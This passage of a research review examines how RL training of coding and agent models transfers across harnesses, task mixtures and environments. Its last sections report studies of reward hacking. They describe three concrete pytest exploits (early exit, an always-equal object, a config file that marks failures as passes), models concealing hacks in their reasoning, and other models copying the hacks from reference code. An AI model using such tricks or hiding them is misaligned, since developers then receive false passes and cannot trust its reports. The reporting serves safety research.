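Zhao and colleagues also tested their models on SWE-bench Multilingual, whose 300 tasks cover nine programming languages. The starting model solved 67.9%. Training on all tasks raised the score to 69.4%, and the merged model reached 71.8%.

The training data included tasks in four languages, so this only partly tests the agent on new languages. The harness also changed, from R2E-Gym's to SWE-agent. A cleaner test would be to train an agent on one language and report its scores in each of the others, using the same harness.

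### Changing the harness

A harness can affect the score as much as training does. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested an unchanged model in two versions of one harness. The standard version kept the whole conversation in order, while the modified one shortened old tool results as the context filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a small context of 20,480 tokens and an eight-minute limit, the modified version raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, a gain of 17 percentage points.

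The harness matters less in some conditions than in others. In its main comparison, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

A gain measured in one harness may not appear in another. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on all tasks together, it gained 2.9 points in its training harness. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a corrected version of the benchmark that they ran in mini-swe-agent, it scored 81.6%, the same as the starting model. The model trained on equal numbers of tasks from each class gained only 0.7 points there.

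The high starting score doesn't fully explain the missing gain, since the merged model reached 86.2% on the same tasks. But the tasks changed along with the harness, and some models had different output limits, so the result doesn't show that the harness was responsible. It does suggest that gains can disappear in a new set-up.

Other results are more encouraging. Xiaomi's MiMo model improved by about 16 points on average in three harnesses it was not trained in. Mehta and colleagues trained their model in a simple command-line harness, and it also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the Terminus 2 harness and on SWE-Marathon in Claude Code. They did not run either benchmark in the training harness, so it isn't clear how much of the gain, if any, the model lost by switching harnesses.

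These tests matter partly because harness developers release new versions much faster than AI companies retrain models, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes, so an agent may soon work in a harness that differs from the one it trained in. They also matter because help from the harness during training can hide what the model has learned. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) changes the harness as the model learns, then tests repair without the written guidance. Of three kinds of guidance, advice about underlying mechanisms left the model best at repair in that test.

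### Mixing repairs, command-line work and office tasks

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether one model can learn several kinds of agent task at once. In the first stage, they trained Qwen3.5-27B on 4,772 code repairs, 2,514 command-line tasks and 3,800 office tasks. The second stage added more of each, and 3,104 tasks that involved building a whole feature.

| Benchmark | Related training tasks | Before | After stage one | After stage two |
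|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Anything | Office | 12.0% | 51.3% | 64.6% |
| Claw-Eval, success in all three attempts | Office | 60.2% | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command line | 40.5% | 52.4% | 54.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair | 67.4% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| FeatureBench, share of tests passed | Features, stage two only | 37.9% | 28.6% | 39.9% |

Office and command-line scores rose substantially. Repair scores had a final gain of only 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 4.0), even though half of the attempts in the first stage were repairs.

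The FeatureBench result may be a case of negative transfer. After the first stage, which included no feature-building tasks, the share of tests the model passed fell by 9.3 points. It recovered when those tasks were added to the training mixture. But the evidence is mixed, because the number of features the model completed in full rose from three to six out of 100 during the first stage.

The team also trained the stronger Qwen3.8-27B on all four kinds of task. This time its repair score clearly improved, from 70.2% to 79.0%, while the confidence intervals for the changes on the other four benchmarks all included zero. The benefit of the same mixture therefore depends on what the starting model can already do.

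### Mixed training against single-task training

To test whether the mixture helped, Zhang and colleagues trained another model on office tasks alone. After the same number of office tasks, the mixed model had reached a peak of 80.3% on single attempts at Claw-Eval, compared with 76.5% for the office-only model. The mixed model's training had also included repairs and command-line tasks, so it had more training in total. The result suggests that the extra training helped with office work, or at least did no harm.

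In a broader comparison, three specialists, one for each kind of task in the first stage, averaged 64.3% on their own benchmarks. A single mixed model averaged 68.4% on the same benchmarks, with about 2% more training tokens and 4% fewer GPU hours. The method gave the specialists a slight advantage, because each could contribute its best checkpoint, while the mixed model's three scores had to come from the same checkpoint.

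The comparison shows that mixing was an efficient way to learn all three kinds of task. The team does not report how any specialist did on the two kinds it was not trained on, so it is unclear whether training on repairs alone would have made the model worse at office work.

Another experiment shows that training on other tasks can interfere with a skill. The team continued training from the end of the first stage in two separate runs. In one, every update used eight tasks of each of the four kinds, and the run stayed stable. In the other, each update used 32 tasks of one kind, and the kind rotated from one update to the next. In this second run, the model began to fail at using its tools, and its reward on office tasks fell to zero by step 25.

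According to the team, three updates on other tasks changed how the model used tools before the next office update, which then used attempts from an older version of the model. When each update mixed the tasks, office tasks could counteract those changes at every step. The collapse may therefore depend on the delay between office updates as well as on conflict between the tasks.

During the Qwen3.8 training run, the model's average reasoning per step grew from 343 to 492 tokens on repair tasks but fell from 338 to 181 on feature-building tasks. A change in behavior on one kind of task may therefore not extend to others.

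### Unrelated agent environments

The most direct way to test transfer between tasks is to train a model in one environment and test it in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues did this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), using five environments: a web shop, questions that require a search engine, a crafting game, household chores described in text, and a simple grid world. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each row is a separate training run.

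| Trained on | Web shop | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| Search | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| Crafting | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Household | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| Grid world | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in each of the others. Five of the 20 scores in other environments fell. The web-shop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% when the model trained in the grid world, but rose to 47.1% when it trained on search questions instead.

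Transfer was much stronger within a single environment. Training the same model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Xi and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer between environments to differences in background knowledge, in what the agent sees and in the actions it can take. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that transfer between domains depends on how much information the training environment gives the agent and how much planning it requires.

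Like Zhang and colleagues, the team got better overall results when it trained models on several environments together. Training on them one after another also worked, and the models lost little of their earlier skills. The models were small and the environments simple, so a large model that already knows how to use many tools might transfer more of what it learns, or might have less to gain.

Some evidence suggests that practice on other agent tasks can help with coding. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no software tasks, raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. None of these studies tested the reverse case most relevant to coding agents, in which a model trains only on bug fixes and is then tested on operating websites.

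### General reasoning

The evidence for improvement outside the training set is weakest for tasks without tools. The earlier mathematics results are weak evidence because SWE-RL's gain came mostly from better formatting and Qwen3-Coder-Next had also trained on text from mathematics websites. Mehta and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues tested their models only on software and other agent tasks, so their gains are little evidence of better reasoning in general.

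### How a model learns to cheat on tests

Training can also make an agent more likely to cheat, and that habit could carry over to new settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this in coding models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that their work showed reinforcement learning can lead a model to cheat using what it already knows about its test environment, and that they found cases in which a model's reasoning was at odds with what its developers intended while its final response looked safe.

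Hu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built on that design. They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 difficult programming-contest problems. These are short, self-contained exercises, unlike the repository tasks in most of the runs above. The reward came mainly from pytest, a common program for running Python tests, in a set-up that left three ways to cheat:

- The code can end the test program with a success signal before it records any failure.
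- It can return a special object that counts as equal to any expected answer.
- It can add a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

Some models learned about these tricks from the prompt. Others learned about them by training beforehand on artificial documents about the test environment, and their prompts during reinforcement learning did not mention cheating. A stricter program, which did not affect the reward, checked whether the code worked. The team counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the tricks, passed pytest and failed the stricter check.

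All four models learned to cheat in both settings. For the setting where the prompt described the tricks, the team tried five versions of the prompt, ranging from one that asked the model to use the tricks to one that forbade them. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. In these runs the pass rate under pytest rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so training had few honest solutions to reinforce. Cheating might spread more slowly on easier problems, where honest solutions also earn rewards.

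The models trained on the artificial documents often hid or disguised their hacks in their written reasoning. The two Qwen models did this for about 30% of confirmed hacks, and Llama and Gemma did it for nearly all of them. In Xiaomi's examples, by contrast, the agents openly stated their plan to look for an existing fix. A developer who relies on reading an agent's reasoning could therefore miss many hacks.

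### Cheating that passes between agents

Hu and colleagues then tested whether other models would copy the cheating. They gave each model three to ten submissions as reference code and asked it to solve a new problem. The submissions came from a model that had learned to cheat during training, and all were written for other problems. The table shows the share of each model's answers that were confirmed hacks.

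| Model | Configuration file, 3 examples | Configuration file, 10 examples | Early exit, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Models copied the configuration file more readily, probably because it looks like an ordinary test file that a programmer might reuse. This makes it hard to tell whether a model understood that it was cheating or just copied a file that seemed to belong there. Most of the smaller open models almost never copied the hacks, perhaps because they didn't recognise the trick or couldn't reproduce it.

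In control tests, the reference code came from models trained only on the artificial documents or only with reinforcement learning. The models given this code almost never cheated, so they rarely came up with these tricks without an example.

The ranking nearly reverses the one in the SWE-Marathon audit, where GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts far more often than Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks, harnesses and kinds of cheating all differed. A model's behavior in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another, and the same is true of high scores.

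This spread differs from transfer through training because the receiving models' weights never changed. The models imitated code they were shown, so the effect should fade once that code is gone, though it can last longer when agents keep passing work to each other. The team set up chains in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing submissions. On problems that a model could usually solve honestly, honest answers generally reduced the share of hacks. On harder problems, cheating continued in several chains after the original cheating agent had left. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common and the agents' justifications for the early exit became more persuasive.

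Asking agents to review their own code, or giving the code to separate reviewers, reduced the number of hacks that got through. The separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

The artificial set-up probably raised the rates of cheating. The team gave the models knowledge of the tricks, left the test program vulnerable to them and chose problems that the models could seldom solve. It counted only these three ways of cheating, so its figures don't measure whether a model that learns to cheat on tests becomes more likely to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging a user's project.
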